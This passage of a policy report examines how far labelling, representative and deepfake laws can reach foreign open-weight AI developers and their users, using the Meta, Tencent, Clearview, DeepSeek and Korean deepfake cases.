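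Meta's exclusion is much narrower. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights in the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta confirms that a business based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU and even have staff in its EU offices work on them. Meta's terms exclude only people and firms, while Tencent's also exclude outputs. Meta's terms would do little to protect it under an output rule, because it expressly allows Europeans to use what the models produce.

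Meta did add a technical barrier. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, found that the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models refused downloads from the EU. But Cerqueira Da Costa notes that Europeans could get such models from Ollama, another distribution site. Meta also acknowledges that it can't see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs, so it would rarely learn that someone had broken the terms.

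Both companies have since published models without these exclusions. Tencent released Hy3, a text model, in July 2026 under the open-source licence Apache 2.0 for "developers worldwide". A user in the EU thanked Tencent on the model's Hugging Face page for dropping the block. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta used the same licence in August for Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model. The companies may have wanted European users, or may have realised that the Act treats open-source licences more favourably than restrictive ones. Some older restrictions remain, such as the one on HunyuanImage 3.0, and they matter more for an image model because people mistake its outputs for photographs.

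### Appointing someone to answer the letters

Some laws require foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country, so that an authority at least has someone to contact. Under Recital 82 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82* reproduces, a person in the Union should be able to give authorities the necessary information "under all circumstances", but the Act's articles require much less.

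Article 54 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a foreign provider of a general-purpose model to appoint a representative before placing the model on the EU market. The representative must keep the technical documents for ten years, answer the AI Office, and resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Article 22, on the same site, requires representatives for AI systems only if they are high-risk, starting in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The foreign maker of an ordinary image app therefore has to mark its pictures but doesn't have to appoint a representative whom an authority could ask about missing marks.

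South Korea's AI Framework Act, which many lawyers translate as the AI Basic Act, requires a representative from AI businesses that have no address or office in the country and meet one of four conditions. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists them:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $660 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) |
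| Users in Korea | An average of 1 million a day in the last three months of the year |
| Earlier penalty | A fine for disobeying an order to suspend a service or correct a violation |

These conditions suit companies that run services. A developer who gives weights away may have no AI revenue and can't count the people who run the model at home. The first condition doesn't depend on AI, so it could still cover a large company that publishes weights as a sideline.

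Even a company that appoints a representative may not have anyone responsible for its labels. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a column by a Korean lawyer, explains that the representative has only three tasks: submitting safety reports for the most advanced models, asking the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supporting the safety measures for systems that do. The company is responsible if the representative breaks the law in these tasks, but labelling pictures is not one of them. The ministry would at least have someone to contact with questions about labels.

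The penalties are small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to tell users about AI or to appoint a representative at 30 million won, about $21,000. The lawyer's column adds that the fine for having no representative is a flat 20 million won. The ministry is also deferring nearly all fines for at least a year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

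*국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only foreign company that had registered a representative by August 2026. The government was already talking to the others informally and planned to meet them by year's end. This is a poor start, but it is weak evidence of what companies will do once they can be fined.

### Fines that nobody can collect

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells police a tool for identifying faces. Some of the people in the photographs live in Europe, so European data protection authorities applied their law to the company although it had no office there. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands announced a fine of €30.5 million in 2024. No authority appears to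 have collected any of the fines. Cerqueira Da Costa puts the total at about €100 million and says Clearview has refused to pay.

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview another £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. Even if the commissioner wins, collecting the fine will be harder still, because American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines.

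American lawsuits changed much more. In 2022, Clearview settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies across the United States. In 2025, a judge approved a second settlement, which gave Americans whose faces were in the database a 23% stake in the company. That stake was then worth an estimated $52 million.

European authorities have looked for other targets. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined heavily for using Clearview, and considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A case like that can't force an American manager to come to Austria, but it could make travel to Europe risky for them.

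The message board 4chan responded more defiantly. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering requests for information. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the British demands violated the American right to free speech. Ofcom replied that it was immune from the suit as a foreign public body.

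The US government has also become less willing to let foreign regulators pressure American companies. In August 2025 the head of the FTC warned large technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign laws might break American law. In December the State Department denied entry to five Europeans involved in online regulation and campaigning, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. A European regulator that fines a small American developer over an open model can expect little help from the US government.

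Ofcom can also ask a British court to make internet providers block 4chan. That would keep out visitors who don't use a VPN. A similar block on an open-model developer's site would only stop new downloads from that site.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a chatbot and publishes weights, so its case allows a direct comparison of the two. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked how the company handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner used the Digital Services Act's reporting procedure to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent personal data to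 China without adequate protection. Under that procedure, the store decides whether to remove the app.

None of this affected the weights, which stayed on Hugging Face. The authorities had no reason to try to remove them, because a person who runs the model at home sends no data to China. Within weeks of the Italian order, the American company Perplexity published its own version of DeepSeek's R1 model, retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons, so removing DeepSeek's copy by then would have achieved little.

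DeepSeek was more cooperative when it risked losing users. In South Korea, it appointed a representative under the privacy law and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. In Italy, the competition authority opened a separate case over weak warnings that the chatbot could invent facts, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Here a disclosure rule worked against a foreign AI developer, but only for the service that DeepSeek runs itself.

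Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU's power over foreign companies comes from their wish to sell in its market, and that a developer who gives a model away has no sales to protect. This is convincing for a small laboratory with no business in Europe, but less so for Alibaba, which develops Qwen, one of the models he describes as beyond the EU's reach. Alibaba has data centres in Germany and sells goods to Europeans through AliExpress. The EU could use its plentiful leverage over Alibaba to enforce a duty to mark the output of bare weights, but EU law contains no such duty.

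### Crimes that users commit

The AI Act's exclusion for personal use exempts most hobbyists who use these models, but criminal law still applies to them, even at home.

| Law | Conduct covered | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing a sexual deepfake without consent | Two years, or three if it shows a minor |
| South Korea, since 2024 | Making a sexual deepfake, even without meaning to share it | Seven years |
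| South Korea, since 2024 | Possessing or watching one | Three years |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images | Five years |

Sharing sexual deepfakes has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, and making them since February 2026. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm.

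The British offence concerning tools is the most relevant to open weights. It covers electronic data as well as programs, so a LoRA trained to produce abuse images could fall within it even if its maker never supplied an interface. The offence therefore doesn't depend on whether weights count as a "system", a dispute that makes the EU's ban uncertain. It would not cover a general image model, because nobody made or adapted that model to produce abuse images.

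American law is less strict about what people keep at home. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, to make thousands of obscene images of children who did not exist. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that the Constitution protects the possession of obscene material at home. The judge left the charges of producing and distributing the images in place, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

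### How investigators found them

The cases that have become public suggest that investigators seldom need to analyse the picture to find a suspect.

| Case | What led to the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh Nelson, England | Offered to make abuse images for an undercover police officer in a chat room | 18 years in prison, 2024 |
| Two men who targeted students of Seoul National University | Victims compared notes, and an activist joined their Telegram groups undercover | Ten and four years in prison in 2024, slightly reduced on appeal |
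| *Anderegg*, Wisconsin | Instagram reported the account after he allegedly sent images to a boy of 15 | One charge dismissed, 2025 |
| Operation Cumberland, 19 countries | Danish police arrested the operator of a site whose users had paid online for access | 25 arrests by February 2025 |
| *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo*, Australia | Complaints about deepfakes of Australian women on a public website | Penalty of A$343,500, 2025 |
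| First conviction under the Take It Down Act, Ohio | The man had used the images to harass women he knew | Guilty plea, 2026 |

A mark on a picture does not seem to have mattered in any of these cases. The defendants sold images, sent them to someone or posted them, which left an account, a payment or an angry victim. The model mattered later, if at all. In the Wisconsin case, prosecutors relied on prompts investigators had found on the man's laptop.

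The table is biased towards people who drew attention to themselves. Someone who makes pictures on their own computer and never shows them to anyone will appear in it only if police search the computer for another reason.

Rotondo's case also shows how much enforcement can depend on where the user is. When the Australian regulator ordered him to remove the images, he was living in the Philippines and answered that the order meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. He later travelled to Australia, where police arrested him and a court fined him for contempt before imposing the larger penalty. If he had stayed away, the regulator would have had to rely on foreign courts or on the website.

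### Suing the services

Nudification services have customers, payment accounts and web addresses, which makes them easier to disrupt than a model file. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, some based abroad. The 16 sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of them had gone offline or stopped serving California. One company, Briver, settled for $100,000 and agreed not to run such sites again.

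The operators who remain can be very hard to sue. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued ClothOff, a service that a classmate had allegedly used to undress her in a photograph when she was 14. The company behind it was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believed that the people running it were in Belarus. The lawyers struggled even to deliver the court papers. The Italian data protection authority acted faster and ordered the company that month to stop processing Italians' data, but the order did not remove the service elsewhere.

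Companies can sue too. Meta sued Joy Timeline in Hong Kong in June 2025 to stop it from advertising its CrushAI nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. The firm had kept placing advertisements after Meta removed earlier ones. Losing advertising can hurt a service that depends on new customers, wherever its owners live.

As with removing models from a host, closing a service mainly deters casual users, and it leaves the models that the service ran untouched.

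### How much this deters

Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. For sexual deepfakes, this likelihood depends heavily on whether the victim finds out. South Korean police recorded 1,202 cases in 2024, up from 180 the year before, and identified 682 suspects. Some cases have several suspects and some suspects account for several cases, so this doesn't mean that police solved 682 cases, but they evidently have a reasonable chance of identifying a suspect once a victim reports a deepfake.

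The chance is much smaller when measured against everyone who makes such images. One Telegram channel that generated fake nudes on request had about 220,000 members when Korean journalists exposed it in August 2024. That year's 682 suspects equal about 0.3% of its membership. This comparison is crude, since many members lived abroad and some probably never made an image. But even if only one member in ten was a Korean who had made one, and every suspect had used this channel, police would have identified about 3% of those Koreans.

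The Korean suspects were also mostly young, with 548 of the 682 in their teens or younger and 104 under 14, too young for criminal punishment. Severe sentences are unlikely to deter a 13-year-old who thinks of the picture as a joke. A clear rule may still help, because schools can teach it and many pupils would rather not do something they know is a crime.

Governments could improve their chances of catching offenders by monitoring what people generate on their own computers, but they would have to search everyone's devices to find a few. Such searches would be hard to justify even for child abuse imagery, and plainly disproportionate for a failure to label AI output.

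The people covered by the AI Act's labelling duty are generally easier to reach. A business that advertises with a deepfake wants customers to know its name. In the earlier example of the Canadian furniture company, the French websites that ran the advertisement would have the company's contract and payment details, and the film star would have good reason to complain. If the company has no assets in France, an authority may not be able to collect a fine, but the websites could refuse its next advertisement. A freelancer who secretly makes pictures for a political campaign is harder to catch, though an invoice or a former colleague may reveal the arrangement.

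The private user who made the fake rally picture is the least likely to face consequences. The user did not have to label the picture, it is not sexual, and the politician may be the only person with grounds to sue. Brazil might act if the politician were Brazilian and the picture appeared during a campaign, since its electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigning in 2024. If the politician were French, Brazilian police would have little reason to search the user's laptop for a picture that broke no Brazilian law.
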